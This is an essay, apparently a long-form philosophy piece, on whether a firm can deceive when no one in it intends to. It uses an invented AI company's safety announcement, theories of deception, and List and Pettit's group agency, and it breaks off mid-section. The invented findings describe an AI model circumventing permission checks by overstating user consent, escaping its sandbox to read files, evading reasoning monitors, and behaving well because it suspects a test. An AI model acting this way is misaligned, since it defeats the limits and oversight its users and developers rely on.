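# Can a company deceive when no one in it means to? Collectively drafted AI safety statements

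## How a true announcement can mislead although every reviewer acted in good faith

AI companies publish statements about the safety of their models, usually when they release a new one. Some are technical reports, called system cards, that can run to more than two hundred pages. Others are short announcements for customers, journalists and the public. Researchers supply the findings, and lawyers and communications staff often review the text before it appears. A statement produced this way has no single author. This raises the question of whether an organisation can deceive people when nobody inside it meant to, which philosophers of language, theorists of group agency and courts have all faced.

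### An invented announcement

In this invented example, a company called Fennick is about to release a language model called Wren. Fennick's research team has tested the model and circulates a draft announcement with ten findings, six favourable and four adverse.

| No. | Finding about Wren | Who strikes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Refuses 98% of plainly harmful requests, against 95% for the previous model | nobody |
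| 2 | Turns away fewer harmless requests than the previous model | nobody |
| 3 | Resists instructions hidden in web pages better than any earlier Fennick model | nobody |
| 4 | Less often reports a task as finished when it is not | nobody |
| 5 | Stays below the company's threshold for serious help with biological weapons | nobody |
| 6 | Showed no sign of underperforming on purpose in tests | nobody |
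| 7 | In internal use, sometimes got round a permission check by overstating what the user had allowed | legal |
| 8 | In an outside tester's trial, used a flaw in its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) to read files beyond it | legal |
| 9 | Has more control over what appears in its written reasoning, so monitoring that reasoning may catch less | communications |
| 10 | Often remarked that it was probably in a test, so its good behaviour there may not carry over to real use | communications |

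Most of these have close counterparts in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its executive summary describes a sandbox incident and some circumvented permission checks in the same few pages as the improvements.

At Fennick, legal and communications review separate copies of the draft. Legal deletes findings 7 and 8, because a plaintiff could read them as admissions that the company knowingly released a faulty product. Communications deletes 9 and 10, because lay readers would not follow them. A coordinator merges the two copies and accepts every deletion, as the review rules require. Research then confirms that the six remaining findings are true, and Fennick publishes them.

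Legal's edits alone would have left eight findings, including the two warnings about monitoring and testing. Communications' edits alone would also have left eight, including the two warnings about the permission check and the sandbox. The merged text has six findings and no warnings. Each team could honestly say that its own edits left readers with a reason for caution.

The outcome depends on the merging rule. If a finding were dropped only when both teams struck it, all ten would have survived, since the two sets of cuts do not overlap. Under Fennick's rule, one objection is enough to remove a finding, and bad news attracts more objections than good news does (few lawyers worry about a sentence on how many harmful requests a model refuses). Suppose, as a toy model, that each reviewing team strikes any given adverse finding with probability 1/2, independently across teams and findings.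 With two teams, a finding disappears with probability 3/4, and all four adverse findings disappear with probability (3/4)⁴, or about 32%. Adding a third team with the same habits raises that to (7/8)⁴, or about 59%, although no reviewer has become more biased.

Fennick's announcement is a selective statement, meaning that every sentence in it is true but it leaves out facts a reader would need to avoid a false conclusion. The overall impression of a statement is what a reasonable reader comes to believe from the whole of it, beyond what its sentences state. Here, the overall impression is roughly that the safety tests found no serious problem, which is false, although no sentence in the announcement states it.

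### What each team checks

At Fennick, research checks that each sentence is true, legal checks whether it exposes the company to lawsuits or action by regulators, and communications checks that it is clear. Nobody is responsible for checking what readers will believe after reading the whole announcement, which depends on which sentences appear together. For example, finding 6 is that Wren showed no sign of underperforming on purpose. Finding 10 weakens that result, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. Once finding 10 is cut, finding 6 becomes much more reassuring, but the researcher who checks it has no reason to object because it is still true.

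Some reviews in the industry do have narrow briefs. When the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check for confidential material and intellectual property and leave the conclusions about risk alone. METR reports that it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review, so the narrow brief seems to have done no harm in that instance. METR also warned readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information.

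A passage that falls within a reviewer's narrow brief can also contain a warning. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person with knowledge of past dealings between AI labs and outside evaluators, who said that what labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information about a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. A reviewer who cuts such a passage to protect a trade secret has a respectable reason, but readers still lose the warning.

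The nearest documented parallel to the legal team's cuts comes from social media, and it concerns internal research rather than announcements. In October 2025 a judge of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia ruled on four internal Meta documents. According to her *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, two of them show researchers passing on advice from Meta's lawyers to remove portions of research on teenagers' vulnerability because government enforcers could use it. She held that the documents lost the usual confidentiality of lawyer-client communications, which does not cover advice that furthers a fraud or similar misconduct. She found only probable cause and did not decide whether Meta had committed such misconduct. Meta called these "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block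 Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*.

Courts have not settled who is right about edits like these. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had backed Meta's challenge, reports that the D.C. Court of Appeals rejected it in July 2026, on the limited ground that the ruling was not a clear and indisputable error. *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that a month earlier a federal magistrate judge refused to apply the same exception to messages in which Meta's in-house lawyers urged changes to a slide deck. Fennick's lawyers are in a better position than Meta's, because nobody is suing Fennick and the findings remain intact in its files, but the edit itself looks much the same.

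A statement can also give a false overall impression even when nothing has been cut. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a Norwegian research centre, looked at an earlier Anthropic card. That card included a British government finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula complained that such regressions appeared "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and it found comparable ones in OpenAI's documentation. This is the judgement of expert readers, and Simula did not test what ordinary readers took away. If Simula is right, restoring Fennick's four findings in small print at the bottom might not help much.

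### Five versions of the story

The published text is identical in all five versions below. The versions differ in what people at Fennick know or want, and in what happened before and after publication.

In "separate rounds", no one compares the final text with the draft. The researcher who does the last check did not write the draft and sees six sentences in a spreadsheet. The coordinator is thinking about the deadline. Nobody expects readers to come away with a false belief, because nobody has considered what readers will believe. This may be careless, but no one at Fennick is trying to fool anybody.

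In "foreseen", the heads of all three teams compare the draft with the final text, expect readers to come away over-reassured, and publish anyway. None of them wants readers to be over-reassured. Legal wants to avoid a lawsuit, communications wants a readable page, and both would be content if readers guessed the truth.

In "Designed", the key decision was made a year earlier, when an executive wrote the review rules. Reviewers work on separate copies, every deletion stands, and nobody may restore a sentence. She chose these rules because she knew they would tend to remove bad news. She never sees the Wren announcement, and the people who work on it are as innocent as those in "separate rounds".

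Something close to this may have happened at Google, though the evidence is mixed. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) described a new procedure that required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up certain subjects. One draft had raised "concerns" that recommendation systems can promote disinformation and unfair results. The published paper said instead that they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". A senior manager had told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. It is much less clear that anyone wanted readers to believe something false. Reuters also described a case closer to what Fennick's legal team does, in which the authors removed a discussion of legal risks from a paper on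 AI systems that leak personal data after company reviews.

In "kept because it works", Fennick's product groups once reviewed their announcements in different ways. One procedure filtered out warnings, though nobody had designed it to. The groups that used it got warmer press and more customers, and their managers got promotions, so other groups copied it. Nobody worked out that it succeeded because it left readers more reassured than they should have been.

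It is hard for outsiders to tell whether this was designed. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that communications staff had growing influence at the company, and he described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about risks. His account is consistent with someone having wanted that effect, but also with it having developed gradually as each year's successes shaped the next year's habits.

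The "left uncorrected" case begins exactly like the "separate rounds" case. A week after publication, several newspapers report that Fennick found no serious safety problems in Wren. The press office collects the articles and the research team reads them. Many people at the company now know that the public believes something false because of Fennick's own text, but the company says nothing.

### Lying, misleading, deceiving and implicature

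To lie is to assert what one believes to be false. The traditional definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), also requires that the speaker intend the listener to believe the statement, though some philosophers drop this condition. A lie need not succeed, and even a true statement is a lie if the speaker meets these conditions. Leaving something out is not a lie, because a lie requires a statement. On this definition Fennick has not lied in any of the five cases, because its researchers believe all six published sentences. Some writers define lying more broadly, such as Sissela Bok, who counted any intentionally deceptive message that someone states. But her definition also requires an intention to deceive, which is hard to find in "separate rounds".

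To mislead is to cause a false belief by any means, on purpose or by accident. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks of C. S. Lewis, so she has innocently misled him. Fennick has misled its readers in all five cases if at least some of them drew the false conclusion.

To deceive is to mislead non-accidentally, and philosophers disagree about what that takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some allow for inadvertent deception, while many others hold that deceiving is always intentional and use "mislead" for the wider class. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* takes the second view, defining deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. Neither view requires a lie. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her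 ex-boyfriend this week, and she truthfully answers that he has been ill for a fortnight. If she was out with him last night and hopes John will infer that she hasn't seen him, she is trying to deceive John with a true sentence, which is called paltering. A person can also deceive by staying silent or by causing someone to keep a false belief, so "left uncorrected" is a separate case. Deception, unlike lying, requires that someone actually be misled, so if every reader had seen through the announcement, Fennick would have deceived no one.

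The philosopher Paul Grice introduced the term "implicature" for something a speaker conveys without saying it. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, someone asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she replies that she has to work. She conveys that she is not going without saying so. Fennick's readers reason in a similar way. They expect a company that reports its safety tests to mention any serious problem it found, so when Fennick mentions none, they infer that it found none. Barb intended her implication, whereas no one at Fennick intended this one.

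### Four questions

Asking whether Fennick deceived the public runs several questions together, and the five cases help to pull them apart.

If deception must be intended, and only what a person aims at counts as intended, then the staff in "foreseen" deceive nobody, even though they knew what would happen. Many people will find that too lenient. If deception doesn't require intention, we have to explain how it differs from Steffi's slip about Lewis.

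Philosophers disagree about whether a firm can intend what no member intends. On the simplest theory in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, a group intends something if and only if all or most of its members do. By that test, Fennick does not intend to mislead even in "designed", where only one executive has that aim. Most theorists think the test is too crude, and some argue that a group can hold a view no member holds. Others hold that talk of what companies believe or intend is only a useful fiction. The encyclopedia replies that people hold companies literally responsible for what they do, which seems to presuppose literal intentions. Hormio (2022), in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, argues that a statement a spokesperson sincerely believes can still amount to a lie by the organisation if it clashes with what the organisation's own experts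 know. Her cases involve false statements, and Fennick's statements are all true, so her argument does not transfer directly.

It is also unclear whether the implied message is the company's own. In *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, an e-cigarette company learns that its batteries can explode. The board hides the evidence and advertises only that the smoke is safe, which is true. The company has told no lie, but it plainly meant customers to conclude that the device was safe. At Fennick, the authorised staff approved six sentences. Nobody approved, drafted or (except perhaps the executive in "designed") wanted the claim that the tests found nothing serious. One could say that Fennick conveyed that claim, or that readers inferred it themselves.

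The last question is who is responsible. Legal and communications can both point to the two warnings they left in. The coordinator followed the rules, and research correctly answered the only question it was asked. We can answer this question without first settling the other three, since a company might owe its readers something for misleading them even if it never deceived them. In "left uncorrected", the company could owe as little as a second post that includes findings 7 to 10.

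## Whether deception needs an intention to deceive

In "separate rounds", nobody at Fennick wants or expects readers to believe anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional definition of deception as, roughly, intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. By that definition, Fennick has misled its readers but has not deceived them.

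Philosophers who keep the intention requirement have changed other parts of the definition, and some of the changes matter for Fennick. Thomas Carson requires only that deceivers do not believe what they get others to believe. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. Michael has deceived her under Carson's definition but not under the traditional one. Similarly, the executive in "designed" has no belief about whether Wren's test results were clean, because she never saw them, but she set out to reassure readers whatever the tests found.

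Philosophers also disagree about whether hiding a truth is enough to deceive someone. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan hold that I deceive you if I hide part of the newspaper so that you never learn about a distant earthquake. James Mahon, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, has argued that this leaves you ignorant without deceiving you. Suppose one reader of Fennick's announcement concludes that the tests found nothing serious, while a second never considers the question and just doesn't learn about the sandbox. If Mahon is right, Fennick can have deceived only the first reader.

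The main reason to require an intention is to rule out accidents. Steffi's remark about Lewis gave Paul a false belief, but it would be odd to call her a deceiver. In *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, Vladimir Krstić (2024) quotes Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, who hold that any analysis needs a non-arbitrary way to separate deceptive signals from merely misleading ones. According to them, the traditional analysis uses intention to do this. If I meant to mislead you, I didn't do it by accident. Krstić agrees that accidents must be ruled out but thinks something other than intention can do it.

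### Mele's keys

The philosopher Alfred Mele argued in 1997, using evidence from ordinary English, that people can deceive without intending to. In "Unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car", "deceived" means "mistaken". Mele found a matching active sense in the Oxford English Dictionary, where to deceive is to cause someone to believe what is false. He once told his son that the son's keys were on Mele's desk. Mele believed this but was wrong, so in the dictionary's sense he unintentionally deceived his son.

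If this is the right sense, Fennick deceived every reader who drew the false conclusion, in all five cases. But in this sense, anyone who passes on the wrong time for a train also deceives, even by mistake.

Krstić replies that the argument needs the unstated premise that deceiving is the same as causing a false belief. He thinks they differ, because misperceiving and miscalculating also cause false beliefs. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Krstić (2025) adds that everyday usage is too loose to settle the question. People say that their memory deceived them, or that someone's smile is a lie, but we learn little about deception or lying from such remarks.

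This seems right as a reply to the inference from the dictionary, but it doesn't show that the dictionary's sense is wrong. Mele could say that the word has a wide and a narrow sense, and that he was using the wide one. The narrow sense is more useful for Fennick, because in the wide sense "deceive" means the same as "mislead", which leaves no word for what makes "designed" worse than "separate rounds".

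Krstić also distinguishes accidents from mistakes, using an example from J. L. Austin. You and your neighbour keep donkeys in the same field, and you decide to shoot yours. If you shoot your neighbour's donkey because you think it is yours, you kill it by mistake. If you aim at your own donkey, but it moves as you fire and you hit your neighbour's, you kill it by accident. An accident involves some outside factor, whereas a mistake departs from the purpose of the act. Mele misled his son by mistake, because he wanted his son to have exactly that belief but also wanted it to be true.

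"Separate rounds" looks like a mistake too. Nothing outside the process interfered with the merging of the two copies, and every deletion followed the rules. If the review is meant to produce text that is accurate, legally safe and readable, then leaving readers with a false belief departs from that purpose. But this depends on what the review is for, which is the question a functional account of deception is meant to answer.

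### When people foresee the false belief

A person obliquely intends a consequence when they foresee it and accept it without aiming at it. Krstić describes a man who bombs a bus to kill his wife, who rides it every day. He doesn't aim at the other passengers' deaths and might be relieved if they all missed the bus that morning, but his relief wouldn't much improve anyone's opinion of him.

The three heads in "foreseen" expect readers to be over-reassured but don't aim at it. Krstić (2023), in *Lying*, counts oblique intentions to deceive as intentional deception. In one of his cases, from the film *Yes Man*, Carl has to say yes to everything. When Alison, who doesn't know this, asks him to move in with her, he says yes although he doesn't really want to. He is only following his rule, but he knows she will believe something false. If Carl deceives Alison, then the three heads deceive Fennick's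 readers. The traditional definition can allow for this by letting "intentionally" cover accepted side effects.

A company with millions of readers can foresee that some of them will misread almost anything. Someone will take "refuses 98% of plainly harmful requests" to mean that Wren is 98% safe. If accepting any foreseen false belief were enough for deception, even honest announcements would be deceptive. A reasonable fix is to count only a false overall impression that the speaker could easily have prevented. The heads would still count as deceiving readers, because they expect ordinary readers to be over-reassured and could have prevented much of it with a sentence or two about the sandbox and the permission checks.

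I think that makes "foreseen" a case of deception. A defender of the narrow definition could reply that the bomb example shows people are responsible for side effects they accept, but this doesn't mean that misleading someone as an accepted side effect is deceiving them.

Oblique intention can't help with "separate rounds" or "kept because it works", because nobody in those cases foresees the false belief.

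### Krstić's functional analysis

Animals deceive each other without intending to. Female *Photuris* fireflies sometimes copy the flash that female *Photinus* fireflies use to answer males of their own species. When a male *Photinus* comes down to mate, the *Photuris* female eats him. She presumably doesn't know what the flash means to him, only that food comes when she flashes. But the flash brings her food only by misleading him, so his error is not an accident.

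Krstić thinks that people sometimes deceive in the same way. In his analysis, M is a behaviour or trait and F is some result, usually a beneficial one. In the standard case:

1. F is the result of M.
2. M produces F by misleading.
3. M has the function of misleading.
4. Partly because it has this function, M contributes to misleading someone.

Conditions (3) and (4) are each necessary for deception, and together they are sufficient. The other two describe how the deceiver benefits, which usually explains why the behaviour exists.

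An email scam shows why he separates function from result. A con artist tells you that a distant uncle in Nigeria has left you a fortune, and asks for $10 to process the transfer. The function of the lie is to make you believe in the inheritance, and the result is the $10. The con artist has deceived you if you believe him, even if you have no money to send. If you see through the story but send $10 out of pity, he gets his result without deceiving you.

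The idea of function comes from Justin Garson's generalised selected effects theory, on which a thing's function is whatever it did in the past that helped it multiply or persist better than its rivals in a population. The function of zebra stripes is to deter biting flies, because that is how striped zebras out-reproduced stripeless ones. Synapses don't reproduce, but some persist while their neighbours disappear, so they can acquire functions too. Garson also holds that a thing's function is its most immediate selected effect, so the heart's function is to beat, and the circulation of blood is a beneficial result. Intentions can also supply functions. If I tell you something to make you believe a falsehood, the function of my telling you is to mislead you.

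A behaviour whose function is to mislead doesn't need a particular target. The western hog-nosed snake plays dead because this deters predators, but it also deceives any harmless passer-by who believes it is dead. Similarly, if Fennick kept a practice because it misled customers, the practice could also deceive a regulator.

Krstić's first human case is a job candidate who follows the advice "don't be yourself" and acts like a confident professional with a tidy research programme. He is thinking only about getting the job. But competition is fierce (Krstić cites a figure of 3.5% of PhDs securing an academic position), and committees hire people who seem like perfect candidates. So the act works by misleading the committee, and misleading is its function.

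One objection is that everyone knows an interview is a performance. Krstić answers that committees, unlike a film's audience, still treat the performance as evidence of real qualities. Similarly, readers know that companies present themselves favorably, but they still treat a safety announcement as evidence about safety.

Krstić accepts that some candidates know they are pretending, and so obliquely intend to mislead, but says that others don't realise what they are doing. Oblique intention is easier to rule out in his belladonna example. Women in Renaissance Venice used this poisonous plant to widen their pupils, which made them look more attractive. According to Krstić, large pupils are attractive because they suggest sexual arousal, but nobody could have known this at the time. The women simply thought large pupils were pretty, so they couldn't have intended the false impression, even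 obliquely.

He calls people deceptive when the function of their behaviour is to mislead, and deceitful when they intend it to mislead. The con artist is both, while the Venetian women were only deceptive.

Krstić treats deceit as a kind of deceptiveness, and it isn't obvious how this fits with oblique intention. A bomb under a bus has the function of killing the wife, but not of killing the other passengers, though it will kill them too. In "foreseen", the readers' false belief is likewise of no use to the heads, because Legal avoids the lawsuit by leaving the admission off the page, whatever readers believe. So either an accepted side effect can be a function, or the heads are deceitful without being deceptive.

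### Signals and mimicry

Several other accounts of deception also do without intention. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, quotes an influential one from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, on which deception is misinformation that is sent systematically and benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. A signal carries misinformation if it makes the actual state of the world less probable, or some other state more probable. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, give the measure behind this. The information that a message m carries about a state q is

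I(m, q) = log₂( P(q|m) / P(q) )

which is negative when the message makes q less likely.

By this measure, an announcement can carry misinformation even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose half of Fennick's models have four adverse findings and half have none, and two teams each strike any given adverse finding with probability 1/2, as in the earlier toy model. A model with no adverse findings always gets an announcement without warnings, and a model with four gets one about 32% of the time. Given such an announcement, the probability that the model had adverse findings falls from 50% to 0.32/1.32, or about 24%. Wren did have adverse findings, so its announcement carries log₂(0.24/0.50) ≈ −1.06 bits of information about the true state.

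Now suppose the teams become so thorough that no warning ever survives. Every announcement is then free of warnings, so the probability of bad tests stays at 50% and the announcement carries no information. On Skyrms's measure it no longer misinforms anyone, although trusting readers would be just as over-reassured as before. This happens because Skyrms uses objective probabilities, which reflect how often the signal and the state actually occur together, and trusting readers don't know those probabilities.

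Birch defines deception as strategic exploitation. The sender gets the receiver to do something that would be beneficial in a different situation, and the receiver does it only because the signal makes that situation seem more likely. Selection must also have maintained the sender's strategy at least partly because of the benefits of this response, though those benefits need not go to the sender. Krstić reads the probabilities here as subjective, which would deal with the problem of the very thorough filter. In Fennick's case, a customer might respond by deploying Wren without extra safeguards, which would be sensible if the tests had been clean.

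Krstić builds on Artiga and Paternotte's account, which is the closest to his own. They call something deceptive if it has the function of causing a misinformative state and does cause one. They leave benefit and harm out of the definition because a white lie can help the listener and leave the liar worse off.

*Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) tightens their earlier account by requiring a false representation that the deceiver causes or maintains, so hiding the truth isn't enough. They therefore agree with Mahon about the reader who never hears about the sandbox. They also hold that deception works by partly copying a model, as a liar's sentence copies what an honest speaker would say. Fennick's announcement fits this description well, since an honest company would publish the same six findings if its tests had found nothing else.

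### What would make Fennick's practice deceptive

None of Krstić's cases involves a firm, so applying his account to one goes beyond what he argues. The extension is fairly natural, because review procedures can persist as synapses do, and other groups can copy them. It also doesn't require Fennick to have a mind. Fireflies can deceive without intentions, so perhaps a company can too, whatever the right test for a company's intentions is.

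In "kept because it works", the account needs a particular history:

- Fennick's product groups reviewed announcements in different ways and competed for budgets, customers or promotions. If everyone always used the same procedure, and it survived only because nobody thought about it, it has no function in Garson's sense.
- The procedure that filtered out warnings left readers over-reassured.
- Because they were over-reassured, journalists wrote warmer articles and more customers signed up.
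- This success fed back into the procedure. Managers who used it won promotions and kept using it, and other groups copied them.
- Wren's announcement went through this procedure, and readers formed a false belief partly as a result.

The third step is the hardest to establish, because the procedure might have helped the groups for some other reason. Short announcements may get more coverage because they are easy to read, and admitting less may reduce the number of lawsuits. If benefits like these explain why the groups kept the procedure, then the readers' false belief is a side effect, like the thumping noise that a heart regularly makes but that doesn't explain why hearts exist.

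Company records could show which groups used which procedure and whether others copied it after it succeeded. That would be evidence that the procedure was selected, but it wouldn't show what it was selected for. Comparing the groups' press coverage wouldn't show that either, because groups with safer models have fewer warnings to publish and probably get better press anyway.

An experiment would be more informative. Fennick could show one group of readers all ten findings about Wren, another only the six favourable ones, and a third the four adverse findings and two favourable ones. If brevity explains the benefit, both short versions should beat the long one by about the same amount. If false reassurance explains it, only the version without adverse findings should do better, and its advantage should mostly disappear among readers who already know about those findings. The researchers should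 also ask readers whether the tests found a serious problem, with "don't know" as an option, to separate false belief from ignorance. The experiment would show how the procedure can produce a benefit now, but explaining why groups kept it would still require the records, including whether they kept it when it only saved legal costs. Separate empirical work would be needed to find out whether real firms keep reassuring practices in this way.

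Garson's rule also raises a technical problem. If the behaviour is the review procedure, its most immediate effect is to delete findings, so on this rule deletion would be its function and misleading readers would be a further result. Belladonna raises the same problem, since its most immediate effect is to widen the pupils. Krstić avoids this by treating the widening of the pupils as the behaviour. We could likewise treat publishing filtered announcements as Fennick's behaviour, so that the immediate effect is on readers' beliefs, though this choice is a little convenient. Artiga and Paternotte's definition doesn't need this adjustment, because for them a trait's function is whichever effect explains why it was selected.

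### Why a first announcement would fail the test

Suppose Wren's announcement is the first to go through this procedure, and nobody designed the procedure to mislead. Even if the announcement brought in record sales by misleading people, it wouldn't be deceptive on the functional account, because nobody has yet kept or copied the procedure for that effect. Artiga and Paternotte discuss a similar case, in which a sudden mutation makes part of an animal population misuse a signal. They call this "akin to a collective error", because the misuse didn't spread through its effect on receivers.

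So the first announcement and the hundredth could have the same wording and leave readers with the same false belief, yet only the hundredth would deceive them. That sounds strange, but the traditional view has a similar consequence, since the same sentence can be deceptive from one speaker and an honest mistake from another. It is harder to accept that there is no clear point at which the practice becomes deceptive. Artiga and Paternotte concede that there may be no principled way to say how recent the relevant history must be.

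A first announcement can pass the test if someone designed the procedure to mislead. An unused screwdriver is for driving screws because someone made it for that purpose. If the executive in "designed" wanted readers to believe something false, her rules had the function of misleading from the day she wrote them. A new company might also copy its procedure from a competitor that had long benefited from misleading people with it. Its first announcement would then be more like a young firefly's first flash, which already has a function because of what earlier flashes did.

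### Objections

Krstić considers the objection that his argument is circular because he uses the job candidate and the Venetian women to support his theory, and then uses the theory to show that they deceive people. He replies that Skyrms's and Birch's theories also classify these cases as deception, and that each case has a parallel in nature. Some monarch butterflies, for example, lack the toxins that protect others of their species, but predators can't easily tell them apart.

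This answers the charge of circularity, but it probably won't persuade a traditionalist. Theories of animal deception leave out intention because most animals don't have the relevant intentions. People do, so a traditionalist can say that human deception is a different thing. Artiga and Paternotte argue for a single account partly because it can be hard to tell whether a monkey's deception is intentional. That is a reason to prefer a single theory, but it doesn't prove that human and animal deception are the same phenomenon.

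The account also seems to include too much. Some people wear makeup so subtle that others take their skin to be naturally smooth. Krstić accepts that the wearers are being deceptive, even if they only want to look fashionable, and points out that we often feel tricked when we find out. But many people don't feel tricked by makeup, and business has many similar cases. If shops have kept prices like $9.99 because customers take them to be lower than they are, then on this account every such price tag that fools someone is deceptive. One can accept this, but then "deceptive" is a much milder accusation than it sounds, and a company could reasonably complain if critics used the word without saying which sense they meant.

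Krstić thinks people can be blameworthy for deceiving others without meaning to, but he says it isn't clear what makes them culpable, or whether they always are. The Venetian women seem blameless because nobody could have expected them to realise what they were doing. Young girls who learned to use makeup while playing with their parents seem blameless too. He concludes that deception is only defeasibly wrong, meaning that in some circumstances it isn't wrong at all.

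Fennick as a company has less of an excuse than the Venetians, because it could survey its readers to find out what they believe. Some of its staff have a better excuse. In "kept because it works", a new reviewer who inherits her predecessor's checklist and has never heard of anyone doing the review differently is in much the same position as the girls.

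## List and Pettit's argument that a group can hold a view no member holds

On the functional account, Fennick could deceive people without having a mind. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that many companies do have minds, in the sense that they hold beliefs and pursue goals of their own. If List and Pettit are right, Fennick might believe or intend something that none of its staff believes or intends, so even the traditional definition of deception could apply to it.

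### Why a firm can count as an agent

Pettit's simplest example of an agent is a robot whose only goal is to stand objects upright on a table. Its sensors scan the tabletop, and it has wheels, grippers and levers to move about and lift things. When a bottle is lying on its side, the robot detects this and adjusts its movements to the bottle's size, shape and position. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) describes an agent as roughly this kind of system, one that reliably forms representations of its surroundings and reliably acts on them to achieve its goals.

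On this functionalist view, a state counts as a belief or goal because of what it does, whatever it is made of. A company's beliefs could therefore consist of minutes, spreadsheets and the people who act on them.

An agent also has to cope with varied circumstances. A sunflower turns to follow the sun but can't adjust to much else, so Pettit doesn't count it as an agent. He describes people on a beach who form a chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but they are not a group agent, because nothing about the group determines what it would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company has standing procedures for deciding what to do when circumstances change, and these procedures stay in place when its staff changes.

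Fennick easily passes this test. If a rival announced a similar model, Fennick might bring Wren's release forward, and if a regulator asked for the test results, its lawyers would prepare an answer. This shows that Fennick can have beliefs and goals, but not that misleading readers is one of its goals, just as the robot has a goal about bottles but none about the colour of the tablecloth.

Pettit adds a condition for human groups. Ants and bees can form something like a single agent without knowing what they are contributing to, but he assumes that people can't become a group agent through a mechanism they are unaware of. They have to go along with the group's procedures intentionally, though they may do so grudgingly, and an oblique intention is enough. Fennick's staff meet this condition, since they know that their edits help to produce a company announcement. But it is hard to see how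 Fennick could have acquired an intention to mislead in "kept because it works", where nobody has noticed the process that favours misleading announcements.

### The discursive dilemma

In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit argue that talk of what a company believes is not just shorthand for what most of its members believe. They use a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in how courts decide cases. In the puzzle, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

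| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority view is that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he isn't liable. This can happen whenever a majority supports each premise but only a minority supports all of them.

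If the judges vote only on liability, the defendant goes free. Under the premise-based procedure, they vote on the contract and the breach and accept whatever follows, so he is liable even though two of the three think he isn't. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, points out that a group could also keep the majority's conclusion and give up one of the premises. He calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can't be certain of both following its members' views on every question and keeping its own views consistent.

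The votes can happen at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier decisions limit what it can consistently say. Companies often face this problem because their announcements from last year are still on their websites.

### The impossibility theorem

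List and Pettit prove that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least four propositions: P, Q, "P and Q", and the denial of "P and Q". It assumes that each person's judgements have three properties:

- They are complete, so the person accepts either a proposition or its denial.
- They are consistent, so the person never accepts both.
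- They are deductively closed, so the person accepts whatever follows from what they already accept.

According to the theorem, no rule for combining these judgements can guarantee that the group's judgements have the same three properties while also meeting three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of members' rational views.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which view.
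- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on what members think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

To prove this, suppose that one member accepts both P and Q, a second accepts only P, and a third accepts only Q. Then P, Q and the denial of "P and Q" each have two supporters. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters matters, so the group must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself, because P and Q imply "P and Q". If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q" even though it has rejected P.

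If one member of a two-person group accepts both P and Q and the other accepts only P, then "P and Q" and its denial have one supporter each. The group must then accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which leaves its views incomplete. The proof extends to larger groups by adding people in pairs, where one accepts both P and Q and the other rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to every proposition, so the ties remain.

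Real groups avoid the theorem's result by giving up one of its conditions. Members can talk until their views line up, which avoids the combinations of views that make the group's judgments inconsistent. They can also give someone the authority to settle disputes, which List and Pettit say is implicitly the role of directors in many companies. The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because it treats premises differently from conclusions. A group that requires unanimity gives up completeness, because it has no view on anything its members disagree about.

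List and Pettit also argue, in *Group agency and supervenience* (2006), that a group's judgements depend entirely on its members' judgements. But for the group to be rational, its judgement on one proposition generally has to depend on what members think about many propositions. So even if we know that every member rejects a claim, we may not know whether the group accepts it.

### Three teams and three premises

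Suppose Fennick's research, legal and communications teams meet before publication and vote on three claims:

- Readers will take the announcement as complete.
- The four missing findings would alarm them.
- The omission benefits Fennick if it spares readers that alarm.

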